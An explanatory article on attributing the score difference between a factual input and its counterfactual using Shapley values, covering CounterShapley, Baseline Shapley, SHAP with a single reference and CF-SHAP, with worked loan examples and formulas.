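# Shapley values between a factual input and its counterfactual: how the attribution works and what it assumes

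## Shapley values and counterfactual explanations: the two ideas combined

A counterfactual explanation shows how a model's input would have had to differ for the model to reach another decision. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a jointly produced result among the players who produced it. Researchers in explainable machine learning combine the two by treating each change in the counterfactual as a player and using the Shapley value to calculate how much of the resulting change in the model's output to attribute to each.

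### Scores and decisions

Many models that sort inputs into two classes do so in two steps. A credit model, for example, computes a score from an applicant's features, such as age and salary, then approves the applicant if the score is above a threshold the lender has picked. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the score for an input x as f(x) and the decision as F(x), which equals 1 if f(x) is above the threshold t and 0 if it isn't.

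*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) gives the example of a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 who applies for a credit card. The model's score is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, so the application fails. With an age of 28 and a higher salary, the score would be 0.95 and the applicant would get the card. Raising the score from 0.2 to 0.49 would not change the decision, but a further increase of 0.02 would.

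### Counterfactual explanations

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their opening example, a lender turns down someone with an annual income of £30,000 but would have made the loan had the income been £45,000. The general form is that the model gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues were writing about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and part of the appeal for them was that a lender can offer such an explanation without disclosing how its model works. The applicant learns how the decision depends on her circumstances, which can help her understand the refusal, contest it, or get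 a better answer next time.

The factual, x, is the input that the model received. The counterfactual, c, is a changed version of x for which the model decides differently. Of the M features, the K whose values differ between x and c are the changed features.

The only strict requirement is that the counterfactual c receives a different decision from x, which is far too weak on its own. Most lenders' models would presumably approve the applicant if her income were multiplied by a thousand, but nobody would learn much from that. Albini and colleagues therefore also require c to be a plausible input and to be close to x by some distance measure. Many methods also aim for sparsity, meaning that K should be small.

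Wachter and colleagues turn closeness into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,c)$$

Here y′ is the score the applicant wants and d is the distance between the two inputs. The search solves for c, then raises the weight λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance function d strongly affects the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. They then looked for the smallest change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search moved one student's grade-point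 average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Minimizing squared distance favors small changes spread over all the variables, and grade-point averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grade-point average added little to the distance.

To fix this, they added up the absolute differences, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies. Minimising a distance built from absolute differences (an L1 distance) tends to give solutions in which most features don't change. The grade-point average now stayed the same for all five students in the example.

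Sparsity also has critics. Albini and colleagues cite research on recourse (advice for getting a better decision), where a counterfactual that changes only a few features can describe an unlikely person. For example, a person's income rarely rises by half while their job, hours and savings stay the same.

Even with all these conditions in place, one input usually has many counterfactuals, and a search that starts from different random points can settle on different ones. Wachter and colleagues think it is often better to give the person several, because the closest one may depend on something they cannot change. The choice of search method also matters. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) ran three methods on one low-scoring applicant from a German credit dataset, and all three found a successful counterfactual. The applicant's checking account contributed most to the improvement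 in two of them, and a different feature did in the third. The attribution therefore depends on which counterfactual c is used.

### Games, coalitions and marginal contributions

In the simple form used here, a cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a number for every group of them. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls a group S a coalition and the number v(S) its worth, the total that its members can obtain together. By convention, the empty coalition is worth zero. In work on explaining models, v is usually called the value function. The definition leaves out how the players bargain and what moves they make.

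The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that i has not yet joined is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the worth of the group with i minus its worth without. A player generally has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition, and they needn't agree. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

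The fraction looks arbitrary until one imagines the players walking into a room one at a time, in random order. There are n! possible orders. In |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S come in first, in any sequence, then i, then everybody else. So the fraction is the probability that i, on entering, finds exactly the members of S in the room. The same quantity can therefore take a second form, as a plain average over all orders π:

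$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where P stands for the players who precede i in the order π.

In an invented game with two players, A alone earns 30, B alone earns 10, and together they earn 60. The players can enter in two orders. If A enters first, A adds 30 and B then adds 60 − 30 = 30. If B enters first, B adds 10 and A then adds 60 − 10 = 50. A's share is the average of 30 and 50, which is 40. B's share is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20.

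We get the same numbers if A keeps the 30 it can earn alone, B keeps the 10 it can earn alone, and they split the remaining 20 equally. That 20 appears only when both are present and is called the pair's interaction dividend, or Harsanyi dividend.

### Why this rule

Splitting the surplus in half is only one possible division, so a user of the formula will want a reason for choosing it. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, gave one by listing properties that a division ought to have and proving that exactly one rule has them all. Serrano's version lists four properties.

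- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of all the players together. (Where the empty coalition has a value other than zero, they add up to v(N) − v(∅).)
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Serrano's term is dummy player.
- Additivity: if the worth of every coalition in one game is the sum of its worths in two other games, each player's share is also the sum of the shares in those two.

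Shapley needed only three axioms. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, gives their original wording. There, efficiency applies to any group T for which players outside T never change the value of a coalition they join. The members of T must share v(T) among themselves. Adding a null player to T doesn't change v(T), so the null player's share must be zero.

The proof that only one rule will do is short enough to sketch. Any game breaks up into interaction dividends, one for each group u of players. Belahcen and Mussard give the formula, which in the notation used here is

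$$\Delta_u=\sum_{T\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

In the two-player game, the pair's dividend is 60 − 30 − 10 = 20. The worth of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it. The dividend Δ_u of each group u can be treated as a separate game, in which a coalition is worth Δ_u if it contains every member of u and zero otherwise. Players outside u are null players, so they get zero. Players inside u are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency those shares add up to Δ_u, so each member gets Δ_u divided by the size of u. By additivity, a player's share in the full game must be the sum of its shares in these separate games, so the axioms determine it uniquely.

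That argument relies heavily on additivity, the axiom with the weakest claim to be about fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. But it does have a concrete meaning for models. If a score is the sum of the scores of two smaller models, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Serrano credits Peyton Young with an alternative argument from 1985, which drops both additivity and the null player axiom. It requires instead that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement leads to the same formula.

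The name "efficiency" is slightly misleading, as Serrano also remarks. The axiom guarantees only that the shares add up to the total, not that the full set of players is the best coalition. In a model, a partly changed input may well score higher than the complete counterfactual.

A feature whose value changes only a little can get a larger share than one whose value changes a lot. Serrano shows the same effect in a parliament of 100 seats, where passing a law takes 51 votes. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one seat each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. The one-seat parties can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so they are null players and get zero. The party with 5 seats gets 1/3, the same as each party with 46, because any two of these three parties make a majority and none of them can reach one without another of the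 three.

The theorem determines how to divide the total only after someone has specified the value function v. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this choice as often the most consequential one in this family of methods, and they argue that no way of attributing a prediction to features is free of assumptions.

### SHAP

The best-known use of the Shapley value on models is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are all M features of the input x, and the total to divide is the gap between the model's average score and f(x). Features in the coalition S keep their values from x. The others also need values, since most models can't run with blanks, and in practice SHAP takes these from a background dataset, typically the training data or a sample of it. v(S) is then the mean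 of f over all background inputs z, with the features in S set to their values from x and the rest to their values from z. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the values of the features in S; filling in the other values without regard to those in S is an approximation that treats the features as independent. For a linear model, this makes a feature's share its weight times the difference between its value in x and its average value in the background. By efficiency, the shares add up to f(x) minus the average score over the background, so they depend on which inputs the user puts there.

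### What remains to divide

SHAP, used in this standard way, compares an applicant with a group of people. A counterfactual compares her with a slightly different version of herself, but it only lists the changes. One of the law students in the experiment by Wachter and colleagues was black, had an exam score of 28, and had a predicted grade of −0.77 on a scale where 0 is average. The counterfactual changed the exam score to 33.5 and race to "white", which together raised the prediction to average. The student can't tell from this list whether race accounts for 0.70 of that rise or 0.07, and the difference matters a great deal. Albini and colleagues note that a search may also alter a feature only to make c more plausible, with no effect on the model's decision.

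Belahcen and Mussard similarly note that methods for generating counterfactuals identify what changed between the two inputs, but usually not how much each change contributed. The Shapley value can fill this gap by treating the changed features as players and dividing a total among them. The total is the difference in score between the two inputs, f(c) − f(x), which is 0.77 for the law student and 0.75 for the credit card applicant.

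## Dividing the difference between one factual and one counterfactual

Meulemeester and colleagues divide f(c) − f(x) using only the model and the two inputs, without data from other applicants. The factual x is the starting point and the counterfactual c is the end point.

The choice of reference matters even in simple models. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender among its inputs. If the reference has the average value of every feature, a person of average height and weight gets a share of zero for both, however large their coefficients are. If the reference is all zeros, the shares depend on what zero stands for, and a feature such as gender has no natural zero.

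Suppose a refused applicant earns exactly the average income. In a linear model, comparing her with the average applicant gives her income a share of zero, even if only a higher income would have got her the loan. That share is correct, because her income doesn't explain why her score differs from the average. But she wants to know what separates her from an approval, and f(c) − f(x) measures that gap in the units of the model's output.

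### CounterShapley

Meulemeester and colleagues call their method CounterShapley. The players are the K changed features. For each coalition S, the method builds a mixed input, with counterfactual values for the features in S and factual values for everything else. The value function is the model's score on that input:

$$v(S)=f\bigl(c_S,\;x_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

The empty coalition leaves the factual unchanged, so v(∅) = f(x). The full coalition produces the counterfactual, so v(N) = f(c). Each changed feature gets its Shapley value in this game. With K players, the weight for each coalition S is |S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!.

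In an invented loan example, the counterfactual gives the applicant a higher income, lower debt and an older bank account. Applying or omitting each of these three changes produces eight possible inputs, including the factual and the counterfactual.

| Changes made | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.40 |
| Debt | 0.25 |
| Account age | 0.20 |
| Income and debt | 0.65 |
| Income and account age | 0.45 |
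| Debt and account age | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The difference to divide is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The change in income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes last, so no single number in the table can serve as "the effect of income". The formula gives weight 1/3 to the case where income comes first, 1/6 to each of the two cases where exactly one other change precedes it, and 1/3 to the case where it comes last:

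$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13(0.40-0.20)+\tfrac16(0.65-0.25)+\tfrac16(0.45-0.20)+\tfrac13(0.80-0.25)\approx0.358$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac13(0.25-0.20)+\tfrac16(0.65-0.40)+\tfrac16(0.25-0.20)+\tfrac13(0.80-0.45)\approx0.183$$

$$\phi_{\text{account age}}=\tfrac13(0.20-0.20)+\tfrac16(0.45-0.40)+\tfrac16(0.25-0.25)+\tfrac13(0.80-0.65)\approx0.058$$

Before rounding, the shares add up to exactly 0.60. Meulemeester and colleagues also report each share as a percentage of the total. In this example, income gets about 60%, debt 31% and account age 10%. For their credit card applicant, salary gets 53.3% and age 46.7%.

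The paper's printed pseudocode gives the wrong weight, so it is better to program the method from the Shapley formula itself. In the pseudocode, L is the size of a coalition that already includes feature i, but the weight L!(K − L − 1)!/K! is for a coalition of size L without i. At the last step, where L = K, this weight would require the factorial of −1. The correct weight is (L − 1)!(K − L)!/K!.

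### The same shares from the interaction dividends

The shares don't reveal how much of the 0.60 the changes achieve separately and how much they achieve only together. The interaction dividends do. A single feature's dividend is just its separate effect. For income and debt together, the dividend is

$$\Delta_{\text{income, debt}}=0.65-0.40-0.25+0.20=0.20$$

For all three features, the same rule of alternating signs gives

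$$\Delta_{\text{all}}=0.80-(0.65+0.45+0.25)+(0.40+0.25+0.20)-0.20=0.10$$

An equal split of each dividend leads back to the same shares:

| Group | Dividend | To income | To debt | To account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.200 | | |
| Debt | 0.05 | | 0.050 | |
| Account age | 0.00 | | | 0.000 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | |
| Income and account age | 0.05 | 0.025 | | 0.025 |
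| Debt and account age | 0.00 | | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.358 | 0.183 | 0.058 |

So interactions account for 0.35 of the 0.60 difference, which is more than half. Changing account age alone has no effect, so its whole share comes from interactions with other features.

The two calculations must agree because the equal split follows from Shapley's axioms. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) states the result for any move between two inputs and calls the resulting shares finite-change Shapley values. The paper builds on sensitivity analysis, the study of how changes in a model's inputs alter its output, where researchers had long split a finite change into separate effects and interactions.

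They also prove that when no dividend is negative, each share lies between two simpler numbers. The lower number is the rise in score when only that feature changes. The upper number is the sum of all dividends that involve the feature, which equals the drop in score when that one change is undone in the complete counterfactual. In the loan example, income's share of 0.358 lies between 0.20 and 0.55, debt's 0.183 between 0.05 and 0.35, and account age's 0.058 between 0 and 0.15. These ranges are wide, so a lender that reported only the three shares would leave out how strongly the effect of paying off debt depends on what else the applicant does.

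The ranges narrow as the counterfactual moves closer to the factual. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if the model is differentiable and the changes are tiny, a feature's share is approximately the slope of the score with respect to that feature times the feature's change. Interactions shrink faster than the separate effects, so little interaction remains to be split among the features.

At the other extreme, the entire difference can come from an interaction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, as the input moves from (0, 0) to (5, 1). The output stays at 0 if only one number changes and rises to 1 if both do. The pair's dividend is therefore 1, and each feature gets 0.5. (The paper prints shares of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, which don't follow from its formula.) Belahcen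 and Mussard object to equal splitting because it ignores how an interaction builds up between the two inputs.

### Taking the best change first

Meulemeester and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation. It tries each change separately and keeps the one that raises the score most. It then repeats this with the remaining changes, adding each to those already kept, until it reaches the counterfactual. A feature's share is the rise in score at the step where it changes.

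In the loan example, income goes first because 0.40 is higher than 0.25 and 0.20. Debt goes second because 0.65 is higher than 0.45, and account age goes last. The shares are 0.20 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.15 for account age. They add up to 0.60, as the Shapley values do, but debt now ranks above income. Debt would have added only 0.05 on its own, but because it comes second, it gets the whole of its interaction with income.

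The same procedure can run backwards, from the counterfactual to the factual, each time undoing the change whose removal lowers the score most. Undoing income comes first and costs 0.55. Undoing debt then costs 0.05, and undoing account age costs nothing. Income now gets 0.55 and debt 0.05, from the same model and the same pair of inputs. The Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all six orders:

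| Order of changes | Income | Debt | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, account age | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Income, account age, debt | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Debt, income, account age | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Debt, account age, income | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Account age, income, debt | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Account age, debt, income | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.183 | 0.058 |

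If the changed features did not interact in the model, every row would be identical and the greedy method would give the exact Shapley values.

Meulemeester and colleagues show a similar reversal in an example with four changes. A 20-year-old man in New York with a salary of $1,500 would get his loan if he were 30, female and in California with a salary of $2,200. The greedy method changes sex first, for a modest gain, and salary later, for the largest gain of any step. But CounterShapley gives salary only 23.2% of the difference and sex 40.6%, because much of the effect of the later changes depends on sex having changed first. They still consider the greedy order useful for someone who wants each successive step to raise the score as much as possible, but they advise against using it to measure how much each change matters in a model with strong interactions.

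### Unchanged features and the direction of the comparison

CounterShapley leaves out the features that have the same value in both inputs. This needs justification, because a game with all M features as players might divide the difference in another way.

Let j be an unchanged feature, so that x_j = c_j. The mixed input for S ∪ {j} is then the same as the one for S, so v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every coalition S. Feature j is therefore a null player, and its share is zero.

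The presence of j doesn't alter the other shares either. In any order of all M features, what a changed feature adds on its turn depends only on which changed features came before it, and removing the unchanged features from the order doesn't affect that. Each order of the K changed features comes from the same number of full orders, M!/K!, so averaging over the shorter orders gives the K features the same shares as averaging over the full ones. If a lender's model has 30 features and the counterfactual changes three, the lender can work with eight mixed inputs instead of about a billion.

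A changed feature can also be a null player if the model ignores it. Account age is not a null player because changing it adds 0.05 to the model's output once income has changed and 0.15 once both income and debt have, even though changing it alone in the factual input adds nothing.

Another thing that could matter is which of the two inputs comes first. One could just as well start from the approved profile and ask what the applicant loses by moving to her actual one. Call the value function for that game w. When the features in S switch back to their factual values, the others keep their counterfactual values, so w(S) = v(N∖S). Let T be the set of all features that are neither i nor in S. Then

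$$w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)=v(T)-v(T\cup\{i\})=-\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

As S runs through all the coalitions without i, so does T. S and T have the same weight, because |T| = K − |S| − 1 and the weight |S|!(K − |S| − 1)! doesn't change when |S| and |T| are swapped. Every marginal contribution therefore reappears with the same weight and the opposite sign, so every Shapley value changes sign. The applicant's income accounts for a rise of 0.358 on the way to approval and a fall of 0.358 on the way back.

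The dividends do not have this symmetry. Income's separate effect measured from the counterfactual is 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55, not −0.20, and the dividends of the larger groups differ to compensate. A statement such as "more than half of the rise comes from interactions" therefore holds in only one direction, while the shares hold in both.

### SHAP with a single background row

SHAP's baseline is the average prediction over a background dataset that the user supplies. That dataset can have a single row, so SHAP can compare a pair of instances. The documentation of the SHAP software package lists "a single reference value" as an option for larger problems. Meulemeester and colleagues write that SHAP is incompatible with comparing pairs because its baseline is an average, but this only describes how people usually run it.

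Suppose SHAP explains the counterfactual c using a background that contains only the factual x. The average score over the background is then f(x). SHAP fills in the features outside a coalition from x, which produces the same mixed input as CounterShapley, so the two methods' exact shares are identical. Explaining x against a background of c reverses the signs of the shares but keeps their sizes.

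Since version 0.47, the package's KernelExplainer, which works with any model, selects only the top ten features by default. If a counterfactual alters more than ten features, the user has to change this setting to get a share for each.

Even SHAP with a large background is built from such pairs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that a feature's share for several reference inputs is the average of its shares for each one. So Meulemeester and colleagues are right that SHAP with its usual background doesn't explain a particular counterfactual, but this is due to the user's choice of reference.

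### Baseline Shapley and its uniqueness

Sundararajan and Najmi named this calculation Baseline Shapley, or BShap, before 2023. The baseline can be any reference input. The value of a coalition is the model's score when the features in the coalition take their values from the input being explained and the other features take theirs from the baseline. CounterShapley is BShap with the factual as the baseline and the counterfactual as the input being explained.

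Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a better argument for Baseline Shapley than the usual appeal to Shapley's theorem. The theorem gives a unique Shapley value for each value function, but researchers had derived quite different value functions from the same model. They therefore state the desirable properties in terms of the model f. For instance, a feature that f never uses should get zero attribution.

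When features can take many values, infinitely many methods have all the familiar properties. Adding two more properties narrows the choice to Baseline Shapley, under some technical conditions. Affine scale invariance requires that a feature's share not depend on its units, so a temperature gets the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that, if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value in the input being explained does not reduce its share.

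The strength of this argument depends on how compelling one finds demand monotonicity. The property sounds hard to reject, but Sundararajan and Najmi also show that replacing it with another property singles out a different method, which changes all the features gradually and together.

Sundararajan and Najmi's discussion of loans more directly supports using a counterfactual as the reference. They suggest that an applicant who was just refused a loan probably has more use for an explanation based on things she can change, such as getting a high school diploma, than for one that includes her age. The lender can produce such an explanation by choosing a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, since those features then get zero by the null player argument. A counterfactual that leaves her age unchanged therefore gives age zero automatically. The drawback, which they acknowledge,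 is that someone has to choose the baseline, and the applicant has to understand that the explanation depends on it.

Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, reach the same division from sensitivity analysis. Their example is a Ms. X who has failed to get a loan and wants to know which change would help her most. Their method divides the change in the model's prediction, from her profile to her counterfactual, into the contributions of individual features and of their interactions. The full article, *How do I explain that decision?*, appeared in 2026 in the *European Journal of Operational Research*. Belahcen and Mussard describe its rule as an equal split of each interaction, which gives the shares in the loan table.

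Lu and Borgonovo offer this as an improvement on counting how often each feature changes. Researchers often generate several counterfactuals for the same person and treat a feature as important if it changes in many of them. But a feature can change often and have little effect on the score, and a count doesn't show the direction of the effect or any interaction with other features. Lu and Borgonovo also warn that some points between Ms. X and her counterfactual may be impossible, so that the model has to extrapolate. Their algorithm looks for such points as part of the calculation.

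### Tests on synthetic data

Meulemeester and colleagues compared CounterShapley with SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input and uses each feature's coefficient as its importance. They generated the counterfactuals with NICE, which starts from a real instance that received the other decision and then refines it. Much of the comparison concerns how often each feature gets a nonzero score.

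The clearest case is a small decision tree that uses only the first, second and fifth of five features. The figures show the percentage of explanations in which each feature's score was not zero.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterShapley | 44.18 | 20.00 | 0 | 0 | 44.18 |
| SHAP | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| LIME | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LIME gave some importance to the two features that the tree never uses, though not much. CounterShapley and SHAP gave them none.

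The other tests show a similar pattern. In a logistic regression with five features, SHAP and LIME gave every feature a non-zero score in every explanation. CounterShapley gave a non-zero score most often to the feature with the largest weight, and in only 25.49% of explanations to the feature with the smallest. In a random forest with three informative features and three random ones, CounterShapley gave the informative features non-zero scores in 83.83%, 35.53% and 31.34% of explanations, and each random feature in between 3% and 7%. SHAP and LIME again gave every feature a non-zero score in every explanation.

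Meulemeester and colleagues write that the differences in these numbers between CounterShapley and the other methods are not in themselves an advantage, and that the field has no agreed standard for a correct explanation. A feature that NICE leaves unchanged is a null player and must get zero, however the model uses it, so the percentages mostly reflect how often NICE changed each feature. That is close to the counting that Lu and Borgonovo criticise. SHAP with the factual as its only background row would have produced the same zeros.

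In the decision tree test, the CounterShapley percentages add up to about 108. Every explanation must have at least one non-zero share, since the two scores differ, so more than nine in ten gave the whole difference to a single feature. Any method whose shares add up to the difference would have given the same result in those cases. The difference was split more often in a test with a nearest-neighbour classifier and two features. The percentages there were 62.26% and 81.61%, so both features had non-zero shares in about 44% of the explanations.

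Other tests used two features and a visible boundary between the classes. In one, the boundary ran diagonally across the left half of the plot and horizontally across the right half. CounterShapley clearly favoured neither feature on the left and strongly favoured the vertical one on the right, where a vertical move is usually the shortest way across. SHAP and LIME distinguished the two regions less clearly. Here too, much of the pattern comes from the search for the counterfactual, because when the shortest way across the boundary changes only one feature, that feature receives the entire attribution.

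Meulemeester and colleagues trained a random forest to predict bankruptcies among Taiwanese companies and looked at one that went bankrupt although the model had classified it as healthy. The counterfactual switched the prediction to bankruptcy by lowering the growth rate of the company's assets, raising its gross profit relative to sales and raising its net value per share. Slower asset growth accounted for more than half of the difference between the two predictions. The other two changes look like improvements, and they couldn't reverse the prediction without the first. The researchers suggest that the combination might indicate a speculative gain that couldn't last, or that the model might have learned a spurious pattern. The Shapley values can't be used to tell which explanation is right, but they show that asset growth is the first feature to investigate.

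### Changes that are needed but have negative shares

The size of a change's share doesn't show whether that change is necessary for the new decision. If the lender in the loan example approves scores above 0.5, the changes in income and debt are enough, since together they bring the score to 0.65. Account age still gets 0.058 because it raises the score further. If the lender requires 0.7, account age gets the same 0.058, but the application fails unless it changes too.

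Meulemeester and colleagues use a definition that rules out superfluous changes, but programs that generate counterfactuals sometimes make them anyway. In a dataset of adults' incomes, the researchers found a counterfactual in which the new decision didn't require the change of occupation. They noticed this by plotting the scores of all the mixed inputs in what they call a Constellation chart, and couldn't have seen it from the shares alone.

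In one example, a random forest predicts the quality of wine, and one of the changes in the counterfactual, to a feature labelled f3, has a negative share. This change lowers the score for the new class when made alone and when combined with some of the other changes. Yet the model doesn't reach the new decision without it.

Two changes are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wine scores 0.40 and needs more than 0.50. Change A alone brings it to 0.45, change B alone brings it down to 0.10, and both together bring it to 0.55. B's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first, −0.30, and what it adds after A, which is 0.10:

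$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(-0.30+0.10)=-0.10$$

A's share is 0.25 and B's is −0.10, which add up to the total rise of 0.15. B's share is negative only because of the order in which B goes first. Without B, the score reaches only 0.45, which is below the threshold, so anyone who dropped B because of its negative share would lose the new decision.

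## Using many counterfactuals as the reference

An input usually has many counterfactuals, so Belahcen and Mussard consider it important that an explanation meant to guide someone's actions be robust to the choice of search method. An attribution based on a single counterfactual may lack this robustness. If one counterfactual raises an applicant's income and another lowers her debt, CounterShapley attributes the whole difference in the model's output to income or to debt, depending on which counterfactual the lender picks.

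Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that returning only the nearest counterfactual overstates how certain that choice is. Being slightly closer means little when the measurements contain errors, the training data are limited and the search is approximate. Few applicants could make sense of a list of a hundred approved profiles, so Watson computes Shapley values over the whole set of counterfactuals, which reduces it to one number per feature.

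### The same input with two references

Sarpong and Commey give a small example of how much the reference matters. The model multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. If the reference is (0, 0), changing either number alone leaves the product at 0, so the whole difference comes from the interaction and each feature gets 1/2. If the reference is (1, 0), the first feature already has the same value as in the input, so it is a null player and gets 0, and the second feature gets 1.

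Both calculations are correct, and they have the same model, input and total. The shares differ because the input differs from (0, 0) in two features and from (1, 0) in only one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, which might have settled the choice between them.

Another option is to use both references and average the results, which gives 1/4 and 3/4.

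### Counterfactual SHAP

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, do this with counterfactuals. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP or CF-SHAP, is SHAP with a set of counterfactuals for x as its background dataset. For m counterfactuals c⁽¹⁾, …, c⁽ᵐ⁾, the value function is

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(c^{(k)}_S,\;x_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

The players are now all M features, though any feature that no counterfactual changes still gets zero. The empty coalition has the value f(x), and the full coalition has the average score of the counterfactuals. The shares therefore add up to that average minus f(x). The paper runs the game in the opposite direction, from the counterfactuals to x, which only reverses the signs of the shares.

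The definition doesn't specify how to find the counterfactuals. In their experiments, Albini and colleagues took the 100 training inputs nearest to x that received the other decision, measuring distance in percentile ranks. In their benchmark, using a single neighbour worked much worse than using ten.

If every counterfactual scored exactly at the threshold, the shares would add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the threshold, but real neighbours usually score somewhat beyond it. The researchers also tried moving each neighbour in a straight line towards x until it reached the decision boundary. This brought the average score very close to the threshold and barely affected the benchmark results, but the moved points no longer describe real people.

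CF-SHAP is generally not additive across models. A counterfactual for one model may not be a counterfactual for another, or for the sum of the two, so each of the three gets its own background, and the shares for the two models no longer add up to the shares for their sum. Albini and colleagues accept this as a consequence of fitting the references to the model.

### An average of single-pair attributions

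Like SHAP with any background, CF-SHAP averages single-pair shares, here the ones that CounterShapley gives for each counterfactual. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove this for any distribution of references. Let v_k be the game with c⁽ᵏ⁾ as the only counterfactual. The value function above is the average of these games:

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}v_k(S)$$

The Shapley formula only multiplies the values of coalitions by fixed weights and adds them up. Averaging the games first and then applying the formula therefore gives the same answer as applying the formula first:

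$$\phi_i(v)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\phi_i(v_k)$$

So a lender that has computed CF-SHAP pair by pair already has every individual attribution and can report more than the average.

The counterfactuals needn't be weighted equally. In *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, You, Bian and Cao (2024) pair a group of inputs with a group of counterfactuals using optimal transport, which here matches the two groups so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. A counterfactual then counts more for the inputs it is paired with. CF-SHAP is a special case of their method. They use the shares to choose which changes to keep, and in their tests 26–45% of the original changes were enough for the same effect.

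### What the average leaves out

Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.20 and the lender finds two counterfactuals. One raises only her income, the other lowers only her debt, and each scores 0.60.

| Counterfactual | Score | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Lower debt | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Either change is enough on its own, but if the applicant sees only the last row, she may well conclude that she needs both and that each takes her halfway. The calculation never runs the model on an input with both changes, because each mixed input takes its new values from a single counterfactual.

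A single counterfactual that makes both changes could produce the same shares. If neither change had an effect alone and the two together raised the score to 0.60, the whole 0.40 increase would come from their interaction, and each feature would get 0.20. That applicant would need both changes. An applicant who knows only the averaged shares can't tell which of these situations she is in.

Averaging can also make an important feature look irrelevant, because positive and negative shares cancel. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals. They explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. one day, using the whole dataset as the reference. The hour of day had an average share of 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest share in absolute value in more than 60% of the single-reference games.

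They then sorted the references into five groups by how similar their attributions were. The hour's share changed sign between groups, because nine in the evening is busier than the quietest hours but less busy than the peak. It was +140 in a group with an average prediction of 28 rentals and −247 in one with an average prediction of 375.

Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the shares before relying on their mean, and grouping the references if the spread is large. In the loan example, grouping the counterfactuals by which features they change would recover the two separate options.

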